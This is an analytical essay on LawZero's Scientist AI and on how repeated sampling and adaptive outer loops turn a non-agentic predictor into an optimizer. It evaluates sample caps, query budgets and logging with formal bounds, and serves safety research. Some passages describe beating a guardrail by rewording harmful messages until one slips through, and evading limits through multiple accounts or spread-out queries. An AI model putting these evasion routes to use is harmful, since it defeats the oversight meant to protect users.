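# Query Budgets, Sample Caps and Access Restrictions as Controls on Optimization with Non-Agentic AI

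## How repeated sampling turns a non-agentic AI into an optimizer

A non-agentic AI is trained to predict, explain or propose, not to bring about outcomes in the world. A weather model, for example, estimates the probability of rain, but it can't cause rain and isn't designed to favor rain over sun. Some AI safety researchers want to build far more general systems of this kind, because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, which are systems that act to reach goals. They hope that a system that only answers questions could deliver much of the scientific benefit with less of the danger.

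But the people who use such a system do have goals. Anyone can ask it for a thousand proposals, score each with a program and keep the one that scores highest. The model is unchanged, but the combination of model, scoring program and selection rule now searches for high scores, including those that result from flaws in the scoring. Four restrictions might constrain that search: a cap on samples, a limit on the rate of queries, a ban on automatic scoring, and a log of who asks what. How well they work depends partly on mathematics and partly on who controls the computer that runs the model.

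### The Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a detailed proposal of this kind called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research plan. It divides agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Bengio and his colleagues argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so they aim to keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to little more than outputting probabilities, and leave out the goals.

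The core of the system is a predictor that takes a statement from a user, with context if needed, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In the example in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor does not learn to repeat whatever people write. LawZero also requires that no part of the training signal depend on what happens in the world after the system releases an answer, a property it calls consequence invariance.

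A predictor alone cannot come up with ideas, so the design needs a component to propose them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this component the generator. It produces hypotheses and lines of reasoning, and it is allowed to be misleading at times because the predictor has to approve its proposals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar job to an "Explainer". Given a statement, the Explainer samples a small set of other statements that might account for it, and the predictor assigns probabilities to those. The system can average over several such sets to reach a better estimate. Because the Explainer samples, a second run can produce different explanations.

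Neither component keeps memory between queries. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues specify a fresh instance for every query, so that identical queries yield identical results. Their reason is that an agent needs a lasting internal state to hold its goals and track its situation.

The predictor returns the same number every time it is given the same statement, so variety in repeated sampling has to come from the generator or from a user who keeps changing the question. The model itself has no memory, but a user can record its results in something as simple as a spreadsheet.

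### One draw and the best of a thousand

Suppose a chemist wants a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. She asks a non-agentic model for one candidate, reads the explanation and tests the candidate in the laboratory. Her candidate is a typical output of the model, because a single draw reflects only the model's base distribution, which is the probabilities of its various outputs when nothing selects among them.

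The candidate disappoints her, so she writes a short program.

1. The program asks the model for a candidate.
2. It passes the candidate to a simulator, which estimates how fast the reaction would run.
3. It stores the candidate with its estimate.
4. It repeats these steps until it has 1,000 candidates.
5. It prints the candidate with the highest estimate and discards the other 999.

Her program is an outer loop, a procedure outside the model that draws outputs, scores them and keeps some. A loop that makes independent draws and keeps only the best one is called best-of-n, and here n is 1,000. A more ambitious version would paste the ten best candidates so far into the next question and ask for improvements. Earlier scores would then shape later draws, making the procedure an adaptive search.

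The simulator's estimate of the reaction rate is a proxy score, a measurable number that only approximates what the chemist wants. She wants a substance that works in a real reactor, lasts for months, costs little and isn't toxic to people.

Selection pressure is how strongly a procedure favors high-scoring outputs compared with the base distribution. A single draw applies none and has a 1 percent chance of landing in the top 1 percent by score. With 1,000 draws, the chance that at least one lands there exceeds 99.99 percent, and the highest-scoring draw outscores, on average, 99.9 percent of what the model would produce without selection. However, best-of-n sampling cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

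Now suppose the simulator has a bug. For one candidate in 500, its calculation fails and it reports a rate higher than any real catalyst could reach. Nothing in the loop distinguishes such a candidate from an excellent catalyst.

| Candidates drawn | Chance that at least one scores in the top 1% | Chance that the winner is a simulator error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
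| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 86% |

The simulator is equally bad in every row, and only the number of draws differs. With enough draws, a fault that would spoil one attempt in 500 becomes the usual result. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once people select for it.

Some proxies fail less badly. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then, on average, half of the winner's lead over a typical candidate is real quality and half is luck. The chemist overestimates her catalyst, but it is still better than the one a single draw would have given her, and more draws continue to help. The damage in the table comes from rare, very large errors. Choosing a safe number of draws therefore requires knowing something about the scorer's worst errors, and people usually know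 much more about its average error.

In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues warn that an optimizer working against an overconfident model of the world can find "false treasures", plans that look valuable in the model but are worthless in reality. To counter this, they propose averaging over many competing theories. They also prefer training methods that cover all the good answers in proportion to their merit over methods that seek a single best one. A user who repeatedly samples such a system and keeps only the top scorer reintroduces the maximization that these methods are meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues also note that changing a "temperature" setting, among other methods, can turn generative flow networks, the sampling technique they favor, into approximate optimizers. That route requires access to the model's internals, whereas the chemist's program needs only the outputs.

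### What the designers concede

LawZero's 2025 plan names asking the Scientist AI for harmful knowledge and converting it into an agent as the two main ways to misuse it. A user could, on purpose or by accident, build a system that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carries out the answers through external software (scaffolding). If the software also feeds new observations into the next question, the whole system gains the situational awareness that the Scientist AI's design leaves out. Bengio and colleagues describe this feedback as the way to convert the Scientist AI into an agent, and they want to avoid it, at least when they use the AI in a purely non-agentic way.

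The paper also acknowledges that when someone asks the system for a course of action, sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization, even though nobody trained the system on rewards. The steps most likely to have come before a success are the steps that produce success, so sampling them amounts to choosing actions by their results. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plans that do reach it may be the ones that exploit a loophole in the rules. The paper proposes asking questions about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, and using a guardrail to reject risky outputs. Both countermeasures work on the content of a plan, and neither limits how many plans a user may sample.

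The main peaceful use of the Scientist AI is also a loop. The 2025 plan describes a research cycle in which the system forms theories from data and a trained generator samples experiments, with higher probability for those expected to yield more information. Humans then perform or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. A ban on all outer loops would forbid this research, so controls on dangerous loops have to allow it.

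These problems fall outside the formal safety argument that Bengio and colleagues made in 2026, which covers hidden goals that might arise within the predictor. They exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of it. They add that a complete system may be agentic even when its predictor is not. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats these limits and mentions that the organization is currently researching agentic extensions.

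The central theorem shows why the exclusion matters. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar training error, and the factor by which training can raise that share. Bengio and colleagues expect the product to be tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and the training signal contains no information about where those errors lie. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users through 100 critical exchanges each would require 10,000 wrong safety judgments. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000.

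An outer loop can supply, during use, the hint withheld during training. Suppose a well-trained guardrail wrongly passes one in a hundred rewordings of a harmful message. Someone who can reword a message and see whether it passes needs about 100 attempts for each exchange, and can keep each success before moving on to the next. Ten thousand exchanges would then take about a million queries. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the paper also excludes adversarial queries from its scope. But it means that a result that would be practically impossible by chance can be reached with a search of ordinary size. A provider could notice or refuse a million queries.

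### Access rules and screening

In LawZero's March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse the system and write that access will need to be restricted and regulated. They are still optimistic about a safe public interface, and think that two constraints on users may suffice. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the phrasing that the training data reserve for known information rather than somebody's claims. They also could not ask about the behavior of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. A second instance of the system would filter out such questions, along with any whose answers seemed likely to cause significant harm.

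The ban on questions about agents does block scaffolds that repeatedly ask what an agent would do next, but it has much less effect on the catalyst search. "This compound speeds up this reaction" is a statement about chemistry in factual form, with no agent and no obvious victim, so it passes, as do 999 others like it. The chemist ranks the candidates on her own computer, where the second instance can't monitor it. She might even skip the simulator and rank them by the probabilities that the predictor returns.

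The 2025 plan, the March 2026 overview and the main text of the safety argument set no limit on how many queries a user may make.

The proposed screening also evaluates one answer at a time. Before the system releases a prediction, the guardrail estimates how likely a harmful event, which the designers have specified in advance, would be with and without the release. If release would raise the risk by more than a set threshold, the user receives "noprediction" instead of a number. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, the guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, and the system withholds it.

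The formal definition in the safety argument allows the deployment context used in this estimate to include earlier queries, but does not require it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many releases that are acceptable one by one could add up to a larger effect over a whole deployment, so developers must separately check or assume that the full sequence is safe.

The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not. If the threshold for a single release is 0.01, one release can raise the odds of harm by about 1 percent. If the increases in log-odds add up (an assumption that a developer would have to test), 1,000 releases just under the threshold raise the log-odds by about 10 and multiply the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk then becomes roughly 2 percent, even though no single answer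 triggers the guardrail.

For a deployment of limited length, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the releases, using either a fixed threshold for each or a running account. They leave the rules for accumulation and resetting to future work. Such an account would come close to a limit on queries. Under the same assumption that risks simply add, a total allowance A and a per-release threshold α would permit A/α releases in the worst case. However, the account would count only the harms the designers had specified. The chemist's thousand harmless questions about catalysts would use almost none of the allowance, and the chemist would still end up with a candidate that scored well because of a simulator error.

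### Does a loop make the predictor an agent?

The approach assumes a real difference between a predictor and an agent, but a simple example casts doubt on it. The 2025 plan classes a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and an ordinary classifier as not goal-directed because it only learns to match its data. But one could train an ordinary classifier to sort chess moves by quality. The same model would then count as a predictor if we called its output a classification, and as a chess player if we called its output a move. Similarly, language models can be seen as merely predicting the next word, yet developers routinely build agents out of them. If there is always some way to describe an agent as a predictor, calling an AI "non-agentic" offers little assurance.

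The designers can answer by pointing to what training selects for. If a system makes decisions for a company over several years and its reward comes from the share price, training favors whatever raises the price, by any available route. Training on a fixed set of records favors accuracy, and the accurate answer doesn't depend on what the listener plans to do with it, except when a prediction makes itself come true. Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish forecasting an action's consequences from choosing outputs for the sake of their consequences. They don't need a sharp border, because they said from the start that agency comes in degrees. The 2025 plan also notes that even a language model that hasn't been tuned toward goals can serve them with the right scaffolding.

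This seems sound as a defense of the model, but it does not extend to the loop. A classifier of chess moves only rates the moves it receives. Adding a few lines of code that list the legal moves, request a rating for each and play the highest-rated one produces a chess player, and it plays to win because of those lines. The catalyst search works the same way. Each of the 1,000 candidates is generated without regard to the simulator, but the one the chemist sees was selected using it. People can disagree about whether to call the combination an agent, but the amount of selection is easier to determine because they can count the draws.

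### Four controls and three kinds of user

The controls under assessment all act on that count, or on somebody's knowledge of it.

- A sample cap limits how many candidate outputs a user may draw for one problem. A cap of ten would put the chemist in the second row of the table above, with a 2 percent chance of ending up with a simulator error.
- A rate limit restricts queries per unit of time, usually per account. At 100 queries a day her search takes ten days instead of an afternoon. The limit delays the search without bounding its final size, which takes a query budget, a limit on the total number of questions that a user may put to a model or a scorer.
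- A ban on automated scorers forbids programs or models that rate candidates without a human judging each one. At a minute per candidate, the chemist would need almost 17 hours to judge 1,000 of them herself, so the ban works as a cap that human patience sets.
- Usage logging keeps a record of who asked what, and when. It stops nothing by itself. It lets somebody notice a thousand near-identical requests and decide what to do about them.

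A sample cap is hard to define because someone has to decide when two questions belong to the same problem. The chemist can get around the cap by rewording her request or splitting one reaction into five. A Scientist AI could not count her queries itself, because its predictor is designed to keep no record of earlier ones. The provider would have to keep that record outside the model.

Cost will not limit the number of samples for long, either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, if current trends hold, better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that pace, a budget that buys 1,000 samples today would buy about a million in five years.

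Whether a control actually constrains optimization depends above all on the user. The 2025 plan lists technical failures, corner cutting and intentional malicious use as three sources of lost control over AI agents, and the people who run outer loops can be divided in a similar way.

A careful laboratory wants its catalyst to work. It knows that simulators can be wrong, checks the winning candidate by other means, and will respect a sample cap if someone explains the reason for it, but it does not know how many samples to allow. For such a laboratory, a cap is part of experimental method, like setting the size of a trial before it begins, and nobody needs to enforce it.

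A careless laboratory means no harm, but it faces competition and a deadline. Each extra batch of candidates tends to raise the best score, so the laboratory keeps ordering more. Written guidance will not restrain it for long. A default setting in the software might, as might a provider's rate limit that takes some effort to lift, because a careless user rarely tries to get around obstacles. Logs also help if someone reads them.

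The reasoning about proxy errors applies less to a hostile user, who wants the harmful output itself. The chemist suffers if her winner turns out to be a simulator error, but someone looking for a toxin, or for a message that slips past a guardrail, can discard any number of false winners and needs only one real one. This user will open more accounts when one reaches its limit, spread queries out so that no log shows a pattern, and move to a model on private hardware if one is good enough. A ban on automated scorers is the easiest of the four to ignore, since the scorer runs on a machine the provider never sees.

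## Theory: what a cap on independent samples guarantees

A laboratory that wants to cap its samples has to decide how many to allow. If the draws are independent, simple mathematics relates that number to the risk, and the result holds for any scorer, however bad.

### The n-fold bound

Suppose the chemist searching for a catalyst wants to avoid compounds that release a toxic gas, which her simulator ignores. Let p be the probability that a single draw from the base distribution is such a compound. One draw avoids them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Best-of-n can only return something it has drawn, so the chance that it returns a toxic compound is at most

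1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The simpler limit, np, holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

If n is 1,000 and p is one in a billion, the chemist ends up with a toxic compound at most one time in a million. If p is instead one in a thousand, the bound np equals 1, which rules nothing out. The more exact formula gives a 63 percent chance that at least one of her candidates is toxic, and whether she ends up with it depends on how the simulator scores it. A cap of n therefore protects against outputs much rarer than one in n but does little about more common ones.

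The same reasoning applies to costs of any size, as long as no output has a negative cost. The winner is one of the n candidates, so its cost can't exceed their total cost. Each candidate has the same expected cost as a single draw, so the winner's expected cost is at most n times that of a single draw.

The limit np holds for any scorer, even an adversary who inspects all 1,000 candidates and picks the most harmful one. It also holds when the draws are correlated, provided that each draw comes from the base distribution, a condition that adaptive search does not meet.

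Exact formulas for the distribution of the selected output give the same factor. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), best-of-n multiplies an output's probability density by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the base distribution that scores lower. With n = 10, an output with a median score becomes about 50 times less likely, and the highest-scoring output becomes ten times more likely. *BOND* (2024) extends the calculation to models that can produce the same output twice, and the factor still never exceeds n.

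An example in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows that best-of-n can reach the bound. A model has two possible outputs, a safe one and a rare unsafe one. A learned safety filter wrongly passes the unsafe output, and the scorer rates it above the safe one, so best-of-n returns it whenever at least one draw produces it. This can happen even when the filter's average error is small. If the unsafe output has a probability of one in a thousand per draw, and the filter gives it a passing score of 0.5 when the true value is 0, the filter's root-mean-square error is only 0.016. With 3,000 samples, best-of-n still returns the unsafe output 95 percent of the time.

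The same arithmetic applies to the outputs that the chemist hopes for. If one candidate in a thousand is a superb catalyst, a cap of ten samples instead of 1,000 cuts her chance of drawing one from 63 percent to 1 percent. A user looking for a rare discovery needs the larger number of samples, but one who just wants something better than a typical output does not. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-n beats a single draw, by the scorer's own ranking, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit is 99 percent for 100 samples and 99.9 percent for 1,000, so the last 900 samples add almost nothing for the second user while raising the permitted risk tenfold.

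To turn the bound into a cap, the laboratory also needs an estimate of p. Suppose reviewers check m samples and find nothing bad. They can then be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/m, which puts the risk at a cap of n below about 3n/m. To allow 1,000 samples with a risk under 1 percent, they would have to check 300,000. Showing by testing alone that p is below one in a billion would take 3 billion samples. A bound that small has to come from an argument about the model's training, such as the one Bengio and colleagues make about coordinated errors.

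Testing a scorer has the same difficulty. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a flaw confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of outputs can change the average quality of the winner among n samples by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the full range of quality. The flaw stays practically invisible until n approaches 1/δ. A laboratory that sees quality improve up to 100 samples therefore has no assurance that it will keep improving up to 1,000, and Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating.

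The bound also covers only one search. A laboratory that runs 1,000 searches of 1,000 samples each draws a million samples in total, so a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per sample has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing among the outputs it selects. Limiting that total requires a query budget across all problems.

### The same factor in quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arrived at the same factor while looking for a safer alternative to agents that maximize. Her quantilizer, presented in 2016, ranks the actions in a base distribution by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1 percent at most 100 times.

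Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates why the n-fold bound holds. A quantilizer discards all actions below the top fraction q and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to one. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before, which is n times when q = 1/n.

A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 always picks from the top thousandth of the base distribution, whereas the best of 1,000 draws lands there only 63 percent of the time. On average, the quantilizer's choice outranks 99.95 percent of the distribution and the best-of-n choice outranks 99.90 percent. This fits Taylor's proof that, for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become, no strategy achieves a higher expected score than quantilizing. But best-of-n is trivial to run, while quantilizing requires knowing where the top thousandth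 begins.

Both guarantees require costs that are never negative. Suppose half of all catalysts cut a factory's waste by a ton a day, the other half add a ton, and every wasteful catalyst outscores every clean one. A single draw adds zero waste on average, so a bound of n times that average is also zero. Yet the higher-scoring of two draws is wasteful three times in four and adds half a ton a day on average. Carey proves that when the score can miss unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms, no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guarantee, and only copying the base distribution does.

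He also tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a walking figure for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games, but only the one that picked from the top 1 percent in the walking game clearly beat plain imitation of human players. In the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, which is possible because the guarantee limits the harm selection can do but doesn't ensure that selection helps.

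MIRI lists further weaknesses, including poor behavior in repeated games and a strong dependence on the choice of base distribution.

### KL divergence

Researchers usually measure selection pressure by KL divergence, the distance-like quantity

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q is the base distribution and P is the distribution after selection. For each output, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) shows how much likelier selection has made it. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs that P produces. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

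For a quantilizer with q = 1/n, every surviving output has become n times as likely, so the KL divergence is ln n. For best-of-n the ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Samples n | Best-of-n: ln n − (n − 1)/n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n: ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 4.61 nats |
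| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 6.91 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 nats | 13.82 nats |

In a 2022 post on Goodhart's law, OpenAI presented the best-of-n formula as exact and used it to compare sampling with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically train to about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Reaching the same distance with best-of-n would take around 60,000 samples.

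Beirami and colleagues later proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that the n draws are all different, and repeated outputs make the true divergence smaller. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, like a fair coin, and a scorer that prefers heads. Selecting from any number of tosses can at most raise the chance of heads from 50 percent to nearly 100 percent, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats for ten tosses and keeps growing as tosses are added.

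The formula is nearly exact when repeats are rare. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 1,000 samples, this bound stays below 0.01 nats only if no output has a probability above about one in 200 million. Paragraphs of text can easily meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers never do. The error is safe for someone setting a cap, because the formula can only overstate how far selection has moved the outputs.

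A KL limit gives less protection than it might seem to. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that if the scorer's error always stays within a range of width M, selection can raise the average error by at most M√(KL/2). This bound is 0.31M for two samples, but by 20 samples it exceeds M, which is the most the average could move anyway. The n-fold bound, by contrast, still limits rare failures at 20 samples and at 1,000.

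KL divergence can also understate the risk of raising the cap, because it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Going from 1,000 samples to a million roughly doubles the KL divergence but multiplies the permitted probability of a very rare failure by a thousand.

### Light and heavy tails

The chemist also wants to know how far she can trust the winner's score. If each score is true quality plus an error, the winner's error can't be larger than the largest error among the n candidates. How fast the largest error grows with n depends on the tail of the error distribution, where the rare, extreme values are.

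If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest of n errors is at most σ√(2 ln n) on average. The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of λ times each error. Averaging both sides and taking logarithms gives a limit of (ln n)/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest when λ = √(2 ln n)/σ. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the same bound and note that the true value comes close to it. If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 units, selecting among 1,000 candidates inflates the winner's score by at most 18.6 units on average. With a million candidates, the limit rises only to 26.3 units.

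A somewhat fatter tail than this can still count as light. When the chance of an error falls exponentially with its size, the largest error among n samples grows in proportion to ln n, so it roughly doubles between 1,000 samples and a million. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed when its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. An example is an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. Its average is 2, and its largest value among n samples grows with the square root of n.

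| Samples n | Gaussian errors with σ = 1: average largest error, upper bound | Errors that exceed x with probability 1/x²: average largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 1,772 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy tails a KL limit gives almost no control over the score. If the scores themselves follow the distribution in the last column, scores above a million occur once in a trillion draws. Changing the distribution so that they occur once in 10,000 draws, with the rest kept in proportion, raises the average score from 2 to about 202. The KL divergence is only 0.0017 nats, about a hundredth of what the formula gives for the best of two samples. Raising the threshold further can increase the average without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. If the extreme scores come from errors, true quality needn't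 improve at all.

This theorem concerns models trained with a KL penalty. A sample cap is stronger than such a penalty because it limits how much more likely each output can become, whereas a KL penalty constrains only an average. For example, turning a one-in-a-trillion output into a one-in-10,000 output makes it 100 million times as likely, which by the n-fold bound takes at least 100 million samples.

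Heavy-tailed errors can still erase the quality gains from best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues also study a user who keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, which resembles taking the best of many. They assume that errors are independent of quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of the base distribution, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. If the errors have tails about as light as a Gaussian's and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the threshold rises.

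Gui and colleagues find that when quality is bounded and errors are independent of it, the effect of increasing n in best-of-n depends on the tails of the error distribution. With Gaussian errors, the selected sample's average quality approaches the best possible. With exponential tails, it levels off somewhere between the base average and the best. With heavy tails, it returns to the base average. In their simulations of up to 512 samples, quality declined in every setting with the heaviest-tailed errors. It did not decline with only slightly heavy tails, although the theory implies that it eventually would. Experiments with real reward models have produced both rising and falling quality curves.

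As long as errors are independent of quality, the worst result is wasted computation, since the winner is no worse on average than a single draw. Selection does real damage when bad outputs attract the larger errors, and for that even Gaussian errors suffice. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose correct answers score better on average, but the scores of wrong answers spread more widely. A few samples then help, because the averages decide the contest, and many samples hurt, because the spreads do. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

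n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the means differ by one point, this happens at about 7 samples when the standard deviations differ by half a point, and at about 3,000 when they differ by a quarter of a point. A laboratory that misjudged the difference in standard deviations by a factor of two could therefore set its cap wrong by a factor of about 400.

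Evidence on the tails of actual scorers is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly Gaussian across 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The result for uniformly random text was more ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also used a directed search to find a text that Starling scored at 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's usual output. The probability that Llama would write that text was about e to the power of minus 1,340, so no feasible number of independent samples would produce it. They caution that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and that future scorers could have heavier tails.

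Some of this literature uses "heavy-tailed" differently. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies scores between 0 and 1 and calls them heavy-tailed when many outputs score near the maximum. Its theory favors cautious selection in that case and taking the top-scoring output when high scores are rare. One cautious method is to choose at random with a preference for higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) finds that this kind of smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the scorer is poor. A laboratory could therefore reduce overoptimization by relaxing its selection rule as well as by lowering its cap.

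### The base distribution and the location of errors

All the guarantees for best-of-n are relative to the base distribution. If a model produces a toxic compound once in 20 draws, a cap of ten still leaves a 40 percent chance of drawing at least one. The cap only limits how much selection can multiply the base model's risk, so it works best on a model that is already safe without selection.

A small distance from the base distribution also does not imply a small vulnerability. Wahi gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs. All are worthless, but the scorer mistakenly gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. Two methods can each either keep the base distribution or shift it. The first method's shift gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280 from the base distribution. The second method's shift gives 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of only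 0.013. The first method can overstate quality by at most 1/3, which happens when it keeps the base distribution, because its shift makes the wrongly scored output less likely. The second can overstate quality by 0.40, because its shift makes that output more likely.

A second model in the same paper, with five possible outputs, shows how the effect of a sample cap depends on where the scorer errs. One scorer gives its highest mark to a poor output that appears once in 200 draws. Average true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.31 with one sample to 0.68 with eight, then falls to 0.29 with 100 and 0.10 with 1,000. A cap of around ten would therefore preserve nearly all the benefit.

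Another scorer gives its highest score to a worthless output that the model produces half the time. The higher-scoring of two samples then has an average quality of only 0.18, so only a cap of one sample prevents the loss. This happens even though no output becomes more than twice as likely and the KL divergence stays below 0.2 nats.

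## Theory: how adaptive search weakens the guarantee

The n-fold bound assumes that every candidate comes from the same base distribution. The chemist breaks that assumption when she pastes her best catalysts into the next query, so the number of queries no longer measures how strongly she is selecting.

### A hidden 20-bit string

Suppose someone writes down a secret string of 20 zeros and ones, one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities. For each guess, a scorer reports how many positions are correct.

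A guesser who ignores the scores and draws strings at random needs about a million draws on average to find the secret. If she uses the scores, she can start with any string and flip its first bit, keeping the flip if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. She then does the same with each remaining bit, and after 20 flips she has the secret.

If the random guesser also stops after 21 queries, she has about one chance in 50,000 of finding the secret, and her best guess typically has 14 correct positions. The n-fold bound holds for her. With the same number of queries, the adaptive guesser raised the probability of finding the secret from one in a million to certainty.

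The bit-flipper's advantage depends on partial credit. If the scorer reports only "right" or "wrong", she learns almost nothing from flipping a bit and can do no better than trying strings in turn, which takes about half a million attempts on average. The chemist's simulator gives partial credit, because a slightly faster catalyst gets a slightly higher score. But the parts of a molecule interact, so a change that helps one compound can ruin another. The chemist's search will therefore usually be slower than the bit-flipper's.

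### The bits-of-feedback bound

If its random numbers are fixed in advance, any search that receives Q answers of b bits each can produce at most 2^(bQ) different final outputs. Each answer takes one of 2ᵇ values, so there are at most 2^(bQ) possible sequences of answers. The search depends on the scorer only through these answers, so each sequence leads to one output.

Each flip yields one bit of information about the secret string, since the score either rises or falls. Twenty flips can therefore distinguish all 2²⁰ possible strings. A search that used the full score, which has 21 possible values, would get up to 4.4 bits per answer. The limit would then allow a solution in as few as five queries, though it doesn't guarantee that a five-query strategy exists.

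The same count limits risk. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves that if a procedure fails with probability at most p for any fixed sequence of earlier answers, and those answers contain k bits in total, then its overall probability of failure is at most 2ᵏp. The proof adds up the chance of failure over all 2ᵏ sequences. Ten bits of feedback can raise a one-in-a-billion risk to one in a million, and after 30 bits the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

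The n-fold bound fits the same pattern. Naming the winner among n candidates takes log₂ n bits, and 2 to that power is n.

The precision of the scores therefore matters as much as the number of queries. A simulator that prints ten digits can convey 33 bits in one answer, enough in the worst case to cancel a one-in-a-billion guarantee. In practice most of those digits are useless to the chemist, but whoever runs the simulator could tighten the limit just by rounding the scores.

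Yes-or-no answers can reveal much less than one bit each if one answer is rare. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, a tool that stops answering after a set number of "yes" results. With 1,000 questions and at most two "yes" answers, there are only 500,501 possible answer sequences, or about 19 bits instead of 1,000. Adaptive guessing fails for the same reason against a scorer that reports only "right" or "wrong". If the search stops at the first "right", Q answers can form only Q + 1 sequences, so the bound grows about as slowly as it does for independent draws.

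Some current search loops receive far more than a score. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the program around a language model. After each version, the agent could read the results for individual tasks and a full trace of each run. It also kept written notes on which changes it believed had helped, so the search had a memory even though the language model itself did not change.

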